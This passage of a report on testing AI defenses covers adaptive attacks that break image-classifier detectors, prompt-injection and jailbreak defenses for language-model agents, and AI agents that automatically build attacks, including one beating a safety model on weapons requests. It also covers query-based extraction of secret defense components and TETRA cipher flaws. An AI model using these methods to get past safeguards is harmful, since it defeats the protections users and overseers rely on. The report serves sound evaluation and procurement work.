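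The most effective of the ten detectors ran the network repeatedly, randomly switching off some of its units, and flagged images whose label kept changing. Against the digits, the perfect-knowledge attack succeeded 98% of the time with an average change of 3.68. The limited-knowledge attack succeeded 90% of the time, and 98% when the changes were 15% larger. Not knowing the parameters hindered the attacker little, because even a fully informed attacker had to prepare for random draws he couldn't predict. Carlini and Wagner consider this a strength of the detector, since it made the informed attack almost as hard as the uninformed one. Disclosure apparently helps an attacker less when the defense has well-designed randomness.

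Another detector was built on the premise that adversarial changes leave statistical traces in an image. It worked on the digits, but Carlini and Wagner, who knew its design, found that it was reacting to the images' borders, which are almost always blank in the originals and which standard attacks mark faintly. An attacker who knows this can try leaving the border alone. On small color photographs, the researchers found no detectable difference between original and altered images.

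None of the ten detectors withstood the perfect-knowledge attacks. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. But six of the ten had already done much worse than their designers believed against attackers who knew nothing about the detectors, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger standard attack. One detector that read the network's inner layers caught 99% of simple attacks but only 81% of the stronger ones, and it raised false alarms on 28% of ordinary images.

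Results varied more a year later in Athalye and colleagues' study of nine defenses. Accuracy fell to zero for a set of image transformations, the best of which had kept over 60%. It fell from 46% to 9% for PixelDefend, which cleans an image with a generative model. The attack on Defense-GAN, which is built on a similar idea, succeeded only 45% of the time. Two defenses based on adversarial training kept roughly the accuracy their designers had claimed, 47% and 15%. So a fitted attack doesn't always lower the score, and the original claim becomes more believable when a competent attack fails to lower it.

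The designers of the image transformations suggested to Athalye and colleagues that one transformation, which rebuilds an image from patches of clean images, might be stronger against an attacker who lacked complete information about how it worked. Government testers without the contractor's files would be in that position.

According to Tramèr and colleagues, designers tried adaptive attacks on almost none of their new defenses in 2017, a third in 2018, and almost all by 2020. The researchers still broke all thirteen defenses they examined. The designers knew everything about their own defenses, so lack of disclosure cannot explain why their tests missed the weaknesses. A lack of advanced methods cannot explain it either, because the successful attacks were simpler than the designers' own and used only well-known tools. The designers of twelve defenses acknowledged that the attacks worked,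 and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

### Defenses for language models

A large language model produces text in response to text. An AI agent is a large language model connected to tools that let it take actions such as sending email or editing files. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. In a jailbreak, the user words a request so that the model gives help it should refuse. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that work.

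Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve published defenses against these attacks. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually after testing with a fixed list of known attacks or a weak automated search. Nasr and colleagues attacked far more persistently and kept revising their attacks based on how the defended model responded. In one method, a second language model proposed an attack, received the result and a score, and tried again. It had 32 sessions of five attempts for each test case. In another method, a program kept the most promising attacks and had a language model write variations on them.

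| Defense | How it works | Success rate of the new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the untrusted text so that the model can tell it from real instructions | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds protective wording chosen by an automated search | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against known jailbreaks | 100% |
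| StruQ | Trains the model against known injections | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against known injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret key | Defeated in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent a second time with a different request and compares its actions | 95% |

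For comparison, static attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and MetaSecAlign's designers had reported a 2% success rate against their defense. Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the defenses by these figures because they tested each one on tasks its designers had chosen.

In *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that automates adaptive prompt injection, five defenses kept a static attack's success near zero on an agent built with GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model. The adaptive attack got through four of them but failed against the fifth, Progent. The static test made all five look about equally good, so a buyer relying on it would have had no reason to prefer Progent.

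### Separating knowledge from effort and skill

The figures so far do not isolate the value of disclosure. When experts with ample computing time beat a defense that had survived a list of old attacks, their knowledge of the defense is only one of several differences between the two tests. A few comparisons within studies change only one factor at a time, or nearly so.

Nasr and colleagues tested MELON against an automated search for attacks, varying how much information the search had about the defense. After the agent's normal run, MELON runs it again with the user's request replaced by a hidden one. If the agent takes the same actions both times, MELON attributes them to an injection. The search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about this mechanism, and 95% of the time when the researchers gave it the paper and the code. Most of the search's success therefore required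 no disclosure. But disclosure cut the share of attacks that MELON stopped from 24% to 5%, so a user who relied on the first figure would have overestimated the protection against an informed attacker almost fivefold.

The defense in *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (2026) has one component that keeps a record of what the user wants and another that judges whether each action fits. The researchers first ran an existing attack that used a language model to write its prompts, then changed that model's instructions to account for the defense. Against a version of the defense without its special training, the attack's success rate rose from 0% to 12.5% when it targeted the judge, 25% when it targeted the record and 37.5% when it targeted both. The original 0% was misleading because this version rejected almost everything, including legitimate requests.

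Attacks also succeed more often when the attacker has more attempts, even without further disclosure about the defender. *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark of 21 scenarios, keeps the attacking models, the defending models and the scoring fixed and changes only how long the attacker may continue. The first attempt succeeded 0 to 1% of the time. With 15 rounds, in which the attacker could read each response and change its approach, success rose to between 8.3% and 19.0%.

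*Claudini* (2026) measures the effect of skill fairly directly. Its researchers gave AI agents a library of more than 30 existing white-box attacks and a fixed computing budget, and had them invent better ones. Against a safety model from OpenAI, the best new attack succeeded on up to 80% of requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while the existing attacks stayed below 50%. All the attacks, existing and new, had full access to the model.

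Carlini and Wagner had a similar experience with the random detector described above. They had its complete internals when they wrote their first adaptive attack, but the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial inputs. They then found that the quantity they were optimizing varied too much in size for the search to handle, replaced it, and reached the 98% success rate. If they had stopped after the first attack, they could truthfully have reported that the detector resisted a white-box adaptive attack.

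Effort and skill therefore seem to matter about as much as knowledge, although these comparisons use different systems and measures, so their effects can't simply be added together. The gap between a static attack and an expert's fitted attack probably overstates what the contractor's files alone would add. For testers with a deadline, though, knowledge and effort are partly interchangeable. Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors they tested because the designers hadn't released the code, even when asked, and a team with the code could have spent that time attacking.

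The published record may also exaggerate how often fitted attacks succeed. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *AutoAdvExBench* that researchers rarely consider breaking a single defense a contribution, so papers tend to report flaws shared by many defenses. A defense that resisted a determined attack may never have been reported. Most of the defenses in these studies came from research papers, so the results are weaker evidence about a product that a contractor has spent years refining.

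### What it is worth to know one preprocessing step

The best evidence on a single component comes from Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*. They studied black-box attackers who see only the labels. Such an attack usually starts from an image the model already misclassifies and moves it closer to the original while keeping the wrong label. The researchers put ordinary preprocessing steps in front of a standard image classifier and compared attackers who knew about the preprocessing with attackers who didn't.

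The researchers tuned every attack's settings separately for each step, so that an uninformed attacker wouldn't fail just because of bad settings. The results below are for one widely used attack and show the average change needed to fool the model. A smaller number means a stronger attack.

| Preprocessing step | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker aware of it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | n/a |
| Crop from 256 to 224 pixels a side | 4.2 | 3.6 |
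| Shrink from 1,024 to 224 pixels a side by keeping a sample of the pixels | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Round each color value to 4 bits (16 levels) | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG compression at quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Compression by a neural network | 25.1 | 15.8 |

An uninformed attacker wastes changes and queries on details that the preprocessing removes. Shrinking an image from 1,024 to 224 pixels a side in this way keeps only about one pixel in 21, and changes to the others have no effect. An attacker who doesn't know which pixels survive has to spread his changes over all of them. If each pixel changes by a typical amount $c$, the total distance is $c$ times the square root of the number of pixels, so the uninformed attacker's distance is larger by a factor of

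$$\frac{c\sqrt{1024^2}}{c\sqrt{224^2}}=\frac{1024}{224}\approx 4.57.$$

Multiplying the 3.6 for the bare classifier by 4.57 gives 16.5, which matches the experimental result. Sitawarin and colleagues apply the same reasoning to cropping. It predicts an increase of about 14%, and they measured 8 to 16%.

With rounding and JPEG compression, the informed attacker needed smaller changes than against the classifier with no preprocessing. The toy classifier in the previous section behaved the same way, because rounding enlarged small changes. A tester who didn't know about the JPEG step would have found the model more than twice as hard to fool as it was without that step, when the step had actually made it easier to fool.

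Extra queries didn't make up for the missing knowledge. In the two cases where the researchers plotted progress against the number of queries, the average distance leveled off after about 10,000, and the uninformed attack never caught up. This is probably the closest the literature comes to isolating the effect of knowledge, although the informed attackers also used new algorithms designed to exploit what they knew.

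Sitawarin and colleagues conclude that getting the preprocessing right matters more than choosing a better attack. Their results support this for shrinking but not for cropping. With shrinking, the weakest informed attack needed a change of 5.8, while the strongest uninformed one needed 16.5. With cropping, the strongest uninformed attack needed only 4.2, less than the 5.8 needed by the weakest informed one. Knowledge also helped much less in some other cases. For a different attack that aimed for a particular wrong label, knowing about the neural compression reduced the change needed only from 78.6 to 75.8. Good settings typically improved an attack by a factor of about 1.5, and in one case by 15.

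For the drone, a difference this large could reverse the outcome of an acceptance test. Suppose the camera produces frames 1,024 pixels wide, the software shrinks them to 224, and the contract lets testers change an image by up to 8 on this measure of distance. Testers who knew about the shrinking would usually succeed, because they would need an average change of about 4. Without that knowledge they would need about 16, so they would usually fail and the model would pass.

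Other experiments suggest that this happens easily. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) found that researchers had often skipped a classifier's usual resizing and cropping when testing adversarial examples on it. Restoring those steps weakened the attacks. In *From Attack to Defense* (2024), rounding, smoothing and JPEG compression stopped most black-box attacks even at mild settings, because most such attacks stop as soon as the label changes.

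These findings qualify the claim in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which introduced a well-known label-only attack, that such attacks cope with simple defenses better than attacks that use gradients or confidence scores. Label-only attacks do avoid the problem of masked gradients, but the attacker still has to find out which changes survive the preprocessing, and can waste thousands of queries on those that don't.

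### Working out the preprocessing from queries

An attacker can sometimes discover the preprocessing without being told. Sitawarin and colleagues devised a way to do this by guessing and checking. The attacker first finds two images that differ by one brightness level in a single pixel but get different labels, which takes about 40 queries. Both images are so close to the point where the label switches that almost any further change to what the model receives will alter at least one label. The attacker then guesses a preprocessing step and changes both images in ways that this step would remove. If the guess is right, the model receives the same inputs as before and both labels stay the same; otherwise, a label will probably change.

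The researchers tried this on publicly hosted models whose documentation let them check the answers. Identifying a crop took about 52 queries on average, and JPEG compression about 70. Resizing took 632 if the attacker considered every size from 200 to 800 pixels, but about 49 if he considered only common sizes. These counts are small compared with the thousands of queries an attack may need, and the attacker can use what he learns in every later attack on the same model.

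However, the method can only confirm guesses that are on the attacker's list. Any attacker would list resizing, cropping and JPEG compression, but not a cleaning step that the drone's contractor invented. Querying therefore seems most likely to reveal common steps, which are the least likely to be trade secrets. The method also needs a system that accepts any image the tester submits and gives stable labels. Random noise would interfere with the comparison, and Sitawarin and colleagues cite earlier findings that small amounts of it hampered all the label-only attacks of the time.

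Testers can also build attacks that tolerate several kinds of preprocessing. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025) did this for face recognition systems, which differ in the software they use to find and crop faces. Varying the preprocessing while building the attack made it transfer better to systems whose face-finding software was unknown. When the attacker had guessed the software correctly, the variation weakened the attack slightly, but not enough to lower its success rate. This approach works when testers can list the kinds of preprocessing a system might plausibly use, and is less promising against a novel defense.

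### When black-box attacks do as well or better

Some defenses fail so badly that an attacker doesn't need to know about them. One of the nine methods Athalye and colleagues studied detects adversarial examples by measuring how far an image lies from its neighbors. They found that it missed examples the classifier mislabeled with high confidence, even when the attacker didn't know about the detector. Carlini, Rando and colleagues say that attacks without gradients can often break an image defense, although white-box attacks often do better.

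Full access can also lead testers to choose an unsuitable method. Tramèr and colleagues had every defense's internals but sometimes found that a black-box attack worked better, because the quantity they wanted to optimize was hard to differentiate. For language models, the advantage of gradients is smaller still. Text consists of separate words, so an attacker can't change it gradually as they can a pixel, and Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks on these models unreliable. In their one direct comparison, on RPO, the gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time and the attack that learned from the model's responses succeeded 98% of the time. They also got past Google's Model Armor, a proprietary product, more than 90% of the time, using only its confidence scores and flag-or-accept decisions.

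People did even better than the automated search. Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants, who could watch the agent work but had only limited information about the system. Together, the participants beat all 40 challenges. On a subset attempted by both the automated search and the participants, the search succeeded 69% of the time and the participants collectively succeeded 100% of the time. Few test offices, however, could recruit hundreds of motivated people for every system.

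For a language model, a description of the defense and many attempts may thus be more useful to testers than the trained parameters. For an image classifier like the drone's, gradients are still more efficient. If a black-box attack succeeds on either, the testers have shown that the defense fails without seeing the contractor's files. If the attack fails, they can't tell whether the defense is like Progent or like one of the other four in *AutoDojo*.

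### AI agents that attack a defense from its code

If fitting an attack to a defense takes expert skill, a test office might get some of that skill from AI agents. *AutoAdvExBench* measures how well agents can do this. It contains 51 defenses taken from researchers' own code and 24 that Google had rewritten as clean exercises for students. An agent may receive the paper, the code, a working version of the defended model and 1,000 images to alter. It succeeds if the model's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

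In the first version of *AutoAdvExBench*, from March 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defenses, and its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 21% of the real ones. In a later version, Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defenses, and several agents together broke 37%. The task and the information stayed the same while the attackers improved. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so agents can probably do better now. Even in the first version, attacks cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defense. *Claudini* argues that automated attack research of this kind should be the minimum standard for evaluating any defense, whereas in 2020 Tramèr and colleagues thought that nobody could automate adaptive attacks.

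The benchmark also suggests which information is useful. Carlini and colleagues found in early trials that giving an agent the paper describing a defense didn't help and sometimes made it do worse. They say the agents got stuck before the description could be of use, and that human attackers also learn more from code than from a paper's imperfect account of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defenses running in a usable form, obtained usable gradients from 22, and broke 11. No agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for an outdated version of one software library.

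People also had trouble getting the defenses to run. Carlini and colleagues started their benchmark with 211 papers whose designers had published their code, but could run the defenses from only 46. Most of the others failed even after a few hours of work, usually because they depended on obsolete software or lacked instructions. A contractor could therefore hand over all its source code and testers might still be unable to run the defense.

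## The case for keeping a defense secret, and the replies

A contractor may keep its defense secret for reasons other than hiding a weakness. It can argue that the enemy won't have its files, so a test that assumes otherwise may reject a system that would have worked well in the field. Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, make this case carefully and concede some of the points their opponents would raise.

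### Would a real enemy know the defense?

Miller and colleagues, who are mainly concerned with detectors, object to the demand that a detector stop an attacker who knows everything about it. They reason that outsiders in a security-sensitive setting don't know which defense is running, so an attacker with complete knowledge must have help from a well-placed insider. In their view, nobody should expect a detector to defeat an insider, and organizations have other protections for that, such as giving employees only the information their jobs require and watching for odd behavior by people with access.

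They accept that the attacker may know the classifier, because the best type for a given job is often common knowledge, and he can train a substitute or learn a close copy through queries. But they doubt that he can copy the detector, because he may never see its decisions. They add that nobody had shown that an attacker's own copy would flag the same inputs as the original. They therefore propose tests that give the attacker white-box access to the classifier and black-box access to the detector.

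The point about copies is weaker than it looks, because Carlini and Wagner's limited-knowledge attacker had already beaten a real detector by attacking his own copy of it, although he did know what type of detector it was.

Miller and colleagues also tested one detector on small color photographs. An attacker who knew the classifier but not the detector got at most about 13% of the images past both, while one who knew everything got about 25% past. Each figure is the attacker's best result across different sizes of change to the image, since larger changes fool the classifier more often but are easier to detect. Knowing the detector roughly doubled the attacker's success, but about three out of four informed attacks still failed. A contractor with a similar detector would have a respectable white-box result to report and little reason to fear the test.

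An enemy can also learn a design without an insider. If the drone runs its classifier on board, every drone that comes down in enemy territory carries the parameters, the cleaning step and the threshold. The contractor can encrypt them, but that may not be enough. Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023), in *All cops are broadcasting*, extracted secret ciphers from an ordinary Motorola radio. The ciphers were part of TETRA, a radio standard that police forces, emergency services and some militaries use. Motorola had encrypted them and set the chip to run them only in a protected area. A flaw in the radio's command interface let the researchers run their own code on one processor, and they took over a second because Motorola had not configured the memory protection between them. They then recovered the decryption key from small differences in how long the chip took to decrypt data they fed it.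 They began the project in January 2021 and reported their findings to the Dutch government's cybersecurity center that December.

Secrets also leak through suppliers and staff. After extracting the ciphers, Meijer and colleagues learned that researchers at Ruhr University Bochum already had two of them from an anonymous source. Midnight Blue's *All Cops Are Broadcasting* (2023), the slides from a talk by the same team, points out that many manufacturers in many countries held the specifications. The team thinks the most capable adversaries probably had them as well, through theft or a manufacturer in their own country. There are millions of TETRA radios, though, and a few hundred drones would give an enemy fewer chances to learn a secret.

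Miller and colleagues reply that a detector can flag attackers who try to copy a classifier by submitting random queries, because those inputs look nothing like what the classifier normally receives. They also advise against returning "don't know" when the detector suspects an attack, since the attacker could then learn the detector by trial and error. The drone software does return "unsure," but only to an analyst. That protects the threshold until the enemy captures a working drone and can query it without limit or monitoring.

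### The dispute over AI-Guardian

How quickly queries reveal a secret depends on the defense. Zhu, Zhang and Chen (2023), in *AI-Guardian*, presented one with three secret parts: a mask $M$, a pattern $Z$ and a permutation $P$. The mask selects some of the pixels in every image, the pattern supplies new values for those pixels, and the permutation shuffles the labels, so that the label "3" might stand for "7." For an input $x$, the defended model computes

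$$t(x)=M\cdot x+(1-M)\cdot Z,\qquad g(x)=P^{-1}\big[f(t(x))\big].$$

The mask is 1 where the original pixel stays and 0 where the pattern replaces it. The designers train the network $f$ to label ordinary images correctly but give a shuffled label when an image contains the pattern. In use, the system inserts the pattern, runs the network and unshuffles the label. An attacker who studies only $f$ builds alterations for images without the pattern, and the designers expected these to fail once the pattern was present. They reported that the defense cut the success rate of attacks from 97.3% to 3.2% and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 0.9%. They acknowledged as a limitation that the trigger (the mask and pattern) must be kept secure, but argued that an attacker would have to break into the server to get it.

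Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, adopted the designers' assumptions about the attacker. He had the network $f$ and its gradients, and he could submit images to the defended model and see its score for every label. He didn't know the mask, the pattern or the permutation, but he recovered them one at a time from a model that classifies 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits.

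To find the mask, he submitted a blank image and then 784 more, each with a different single pixel lit. If lighting a pixel left the scores exactly the same, the system was overwriting that pixel. There are $2^{784}$ possible masks, or about $10^{236}$, but 785 queries were enough because each query after the first determined whether one pixel was overwritten.

Carlini worked out the permutation without querying the defended model. Training had taught $f$ to switch from the correct label to its shuffled partner when the pattern appeared, so that switch was unusually easy to cause. Carlini briefly tried to push each digit toward every other label and took the easiest one to reach as its partner.

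To recover the pattern, he started with a guess and adjusted it by gradient descent until his copy of the system gave the same scores as the real one. This required the scores for about 78 images, and he could reuse images he had already submitted. Each step recovered its secret perfectly on all 100 trial models.

Once Carlini had the secrets, he attacked the models the designers had released, changing each pixel by at most a quarter of its full range. The attack produced the specific wrong label he was aiming for on 92% of images and reduced accuracy to zero. He describes this as a drop in robustness from 98% to 8%, but the 8% apparently consists of images that got a different wrong label, so robust accuracy by the usual definition was zero.

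Zhu and colleagues acknowledged that the attack fools their defense. They were right that the defense works only if its trigger stays secret, and perhaps also that existing trigger-finding tools could not recover it, but wrong that an attacker would need to break into the server to get it. Carlini criticizes them for never trying to extract the secret through queries and for overlooking warning signs in their own results. In one of their tests, attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time even with a budget twice the full range of pixel values, which is enough to replace any image with any other.

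Carlini's result also depends on assumptions about access. His method for finding the mask requires scores precise enough to show the effect of changing one pixel, and his method for finding the permutation requires $f$. If the owner had kept $f$ private and returned only labels, the attack would not have worked as described. That protection would have come mostly from the restricted access rather than the secret trigger.

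### Which secrets count as a key

AI-Guardian's trigger fails both tests that Carlini and colleagues set for an acceptable secret, even though each user can choose a different trigger, as with a cryptographic key. Replacing the trigger means retraining the network, and an attacker can extract it through queries. Carlini adds that the designers never defined the set of possible triggers and only advised users to try different patterns, so nobody can calculate how hard a trigger is to guess.

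The same two tests sort the secrets in the drone software:

| Secret | Can the contractor replace it quickly? | Can an enemy learn it from the system's answers? | Is it a key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh noise for each photograph | Yes, the software does so every time | No, if earlier draws don't help to predict the next | Yes |
| Random seed | Yes, by choosing a new number | Not with a good random number generator | Yes |
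| Confidence threshold | Yes, but the false-alarm rate changes with it | Yes, once he can see which photographs get "unsure" | No |
| Trained parameters | No, it has to retrain the model | Closely enough to build attacks, in many cases | No |
| Architecture and cleaning step | No, it has to redesign and retest the system | Often, if they are common ones | No |
| Training recipe | No, it has to develop a new defense | Perhaps not, but staff and suppliers know it | No |

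Keeping the seed secret doesn't interfere with the test, because testers can fix their own seed while the contractor uses different ones in the field. If an architecture or a training recipe leaks, however, every drone built with it remains exposed until the contractor develops and deploys a replacement.

Miller and colleagues suggest a defense that combines both kinds of secret. The owner installs several detectors, and the software picks one at random for each input, for example by using the computer's clock to generate a random number. Even an insider could not predict the choice. The choice is then a key, but the list of detectors is part of the design, and testers should see it. The defense also depends on the random number being unpredictable. The Motorola radio that Meijer and colleagues took apart drew its random numbers from its clock alone. By their analysis, an attacker posing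 as a base station could predict one of those numbers and force the radio to use an encryption key of all zeros.

### Delay, cost and the case for two figures

Secrecy does slow attackers down, as the results for Miller and colleagues' detector and Sitawarin and colleagues' resizing step show. Meijer and colleagues spent much of a year on TETRA, and a delay that long is useful if the contractor can build the next version in that time.

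A test report is misleading if it combines this delay and the strength of the defense in a single number, but testers can report two numbers instead. Suppose that with full access they reduce the drone classifier's accuracy to 41%. A second team, which doesn't have the files and sees only labels, reduces it to 68% when given 10,000 queries and four weeks. The first number is the upper bound on robust accuracy. The second is a black-box figure, which means little unless the report also states what the team knew about the design, whether it saw scores or only labels, how many queries it made and how long it worked. The 27-point difference is a rough estimate of how much accuracy secrecy protects while it lasts. Reporting that difference separately credits the contractor for secrecy without presenting it as robustness.

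A buyer might want to combine the two. If $q$ is the chance that the enemy knows the design, expected accuracy under attack is

$$q\,R_{\text{white}}+(1-q)\,R_{\text{black}}.$$

With $q=0.2$, this comes to $0.2\times41+0.8\times68=62.6\%$. That average is a poor guide to planning because a leak affects the whole fleet at once. The buyer's drones would score 68% until the design leaked and 41% afterward, and the buyer might not learn when the leak happened. Midnight Blue, the consultancy where Meijer and colleagues work, has no hard evidence that anyone exploited the flaws it found in TETRA, but it says that exploiting most of them would be hard or impossible to detect.

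The black-box figure is probably generous as well. Meijer and colleagues point out that restrictions on the TETRA ciphers hampered scientists more than they would hamper a malicious attacker, who worries less about the law. Government testers are in the scientists' position, since they have a deadline and can't bribe an engineer.

### More copies, more places to steal from

Contractors also worry that their files could be stolen from a test office. The worry is reasonable, since the TETRA ciphers reached Bochum even though manufacturers had to sign a nondisclosure agreement to see them. If each organization holding a secret has an independent 1% chance of leaking it each year, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 3% with three holders and $1-0.99^{50}\approx39\%$ with fifty.

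The government can limit how many people know a defense's design, and Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't require anyone to publish it. A contractor can show the design to only five cleared testers, who then attack the defense as if the enemy knew the design too. Publication would bring in many more reviewers, but it would also reveal the method to competitors. Legal and technical safeguards can reduce the remaining risk.

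How much risk the test office adds depends on where the model runs. If the contractor ships the model on 300 drones that fly over hostile ground, one more copy in a secure laboratory adds little risk. If the model runs only on a guarded server that analysts send photographs to, the laboratory's copy may be the easiest one to steal. The contractor then has good reason to insist that testers work on its premises or on a machine it controls.

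### What closed review of TETRA missed

Confidential disclosure can also leave flaws hidden from the public for decades, as TETRA illustrates. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) issued the standard in 1995, and police and other users in more than 100 countries adopted it. Most of the standard is public, but for over 25 years only manufacturers and others who signed a confidentiality agreement could see the ciphers. Meijer and colleagues, who had not signed, then analyzed the ciphers and found five vulnerabilities.

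One was in a cipher called TEA1, which takes an 80-bit key. An early step in the cipher compresses the key to 32 bits, which reduces the number of possible keys by a factor of $2^{48}$, or about 280 trillion. A consumer graphics card tried all the remaining keys in 52 seconds. In Zero Day's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, Brian Murgatroyd, who chairs the responsible ETSI committee, said that export rules had made the reduction necessary. Manufacturers knew about the flaw, but the agreement kept it from the people who relied on the radios. Asked why nobody had told the public, Murgatroyd answered that the algorithms were private and available only under the agreement.

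Murgatroyd told Zero Day that the researchers had found three vulnerabilities that ETSI wasn't really aware of. The most serious affects every TETRA cipher. A radio sets its clock from unauthenticated broadcasts, so an attacker can turn the clock back and make the radio encrypt new messages with keystream it has already used. Meijer and colleagues say that anyone could have worked this out from the public documents, and they suspect that the secrecy around TETRA discouraged researchers from looking. Two more flaws, in the scheme that hides radios' identities and in the way radios agree on a session key, became apparent only once the researchers had the secret algorithms. A black-box tester could perhaps have found the clock problem, but probably not these two.

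TETRA is not quite a fair trial of confidential testing, because manufacturers received the ciphers to build radios, not to test the ciphers for weaknesses. A closed review also seems to have been right on one point. Meijer and colleagues noticed an oddity in a cipher called TEA3, and British government cryptographers told Murgatroyd privately that it did not weaken the cipher. Gregor Leander, an outside cryptographer at Bochum, told Zero Day that he and his team couldn't see a way to exploit it either.

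The failure to tell customers happened more than once. *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1* describes a similar reduction, to 56 bits, in the little-used cipher TEA4. Murgatroyd had said that users who need high security should add end-to-end encryption as a second layer. According to the program of WHY2025 (2025), a conference where the Midnight Blue researchers spoke, one version of that layer shortens its 128-bit key to 56 bits. heise's *Digital public authority radio* adds that customers did not get clear information about this.

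ETSI changed its policy in October 2023, within months of the researchers' findings, when its committee agreed to publish all the ciphers. ETSI (2023) now says that public scrutiny lets people find and fix flaws before a system is in wide use. A defense for a military classifier will rarely be published. But Murgatroyd saw nothing wrong with a compromise that Zero Day suggested to him, in which independent reviewers keep the algorithms secret but may publish what they find. For the drone, testers would similarly attack the defense under a confidentiality agreement but could tell the program office everything they learn, including weaknesses the contractor already knew about. An agreement that let the testers see the code but not report on it would repeat the mistake ETSI made with TEA1.

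### What each result lets a buyer say

Suppose the program manager has both figures for the drone and must report each in a sentence. From the white-box test, she can write that the classifier still labeled 41% of photographs correctly after a skilled team that knew the whole design spent six weeks attacking it, within the stated limit on changes. A better attack may lower that number later, but her sentence will still hold if the enemy captures a drone. She can't write that the enemy will achieve the same result next month, because he may not yet know the design, so Miller and colleagues are right that a white-box result is not a forecast.

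From the black-box test, she can report that the classifier still labeled 68% of photographs correctly after 10,000 queries by a team without the files. She should add that this result applies only to attackers who know no more and try no harder than that team. She can't call the defense 68% robust. She also can't credit the cleaning step with any of the 68%, because it may have helped only against testers who didn't know about it.

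If the black-box team had reduced accuracy to 5%, she could reject the defense, and the contractor could hardly object that the test gave the attackers too much information. With the actual results of 68% and 41%, her decision depends on how the military will use the model. She might accept the defense for a guarded server, with a replacement due every few months, but refuse it for drones that the enemy can shoot down and take apart.

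## What Defense Department test policy tells programs to obtain from contractors

The program manager can report a white-box figure only if her testers had the contractor's files, which they usually get only if the contract provides for it. Defense Department policy gives her some direction, mainly in a manual on operational tests of AI, a companion manual on how well systems survive attack, a guidebook for developmental testers, and a 2026 manual on cyber testing. All four address government officials. The contractor owes only what its contract and the law require, so a duty in one of these documents does little for the testers until an official writes it into the contract.

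The manuals state duties with "must" and "will" and leave choices open with "may" and "should." The guidebook is advice throughout.

### The AI test manual

The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101 took effect on December 9, 2024. It focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples, so it covers the drone classifier. It does not apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning, so testers of a language-model agent can't rely on it. The department plans to update the manual when test procedures for these technologies mature.

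The manual's firmest language about attacks concerns live fire testing, a term that once meant shooting at real equipment but that the department now also uses for cyber and other non-physical threats. Paragraph 3.4 requires live fire tests of AI systems to include data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from), interrogation, evasion and extraction. The glossary defines evasion as a deliberate attempt to deceive an AI system or make it produce inaccurate results, which clearly covers adversarial examples. It gives extraction an unusual definition, retrieving information or features from data with AI techniques, whereas researchers use the word for working out a model's details through queries. A test team that followed the glossary literally might never try to copy the model.

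Paragraph 3.4 sets no minimum strength for the evasion attack. A team could run a gradient attack without adapting it to the drone's rounding step, record a misleadingly high score, and still have included evasion in its test. The manual is even less strict about testing the AI model by itself, saying only that such testing "may include" measuring the model's performance under adversarial attack.

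Three paragraphs deal with what testers should be able to see:

| Paragraph | Who has the duty | What that person must do | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7.a(2) | Program manager | Ensure that testers will have access | Training data, its metadata, and the model's technical specifications |
| 3.8.a | Program manager, in coordination with the developer | Ensure availability to the program's test team | Relevant datasets, trained models and the associated data rights |
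| 4.1.c(1) | Operational and live fire testers | Work with the program manager to inform contracts | The developer's computing environment, datasets, architectures, trained parameters and training methods |

The trained parameters, which a gradient attack needs, are named only in the last row, where the testers' duty is to give advice. Paragraph 3.8.a requires "trained models," but a contractor could try to satisfy it with a sealed program that takes photographs and returns labels. Such a program fits the glossary's definition of an AI model as a component that uses computational techniques to produce outputs from inputs.

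Paragraph 3.8.a is also the only one of the three that mentions data rights. The program manager must ensure that they are available, but she can't create them herself. If her predecessor signed a contract without them, she has to negotiate for them with a contractor that no longer faces competition for the work. For programs on the oversight list, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can approve exceptions to the manual, including this requirement.

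The manual also requires every test strategy to include a model card, a short document on a model's intended use, limitations and measured performance, and a data card, which does the same for a dataset. The drone's contractor could fill in both honestly without describing the cleaning step.

### Does checking performance include attacking the model?

Under paragraph 4.1.c(1), the access that testers seek through the contract should be detailed enough "to evaluate developer's model performance results." A contractor could read this narrowly. To check its report that the classifier labels 94% of untouched photographs correctly, testers can run the classifier on their own photographs, without the parameters or the code of the cleaning step.

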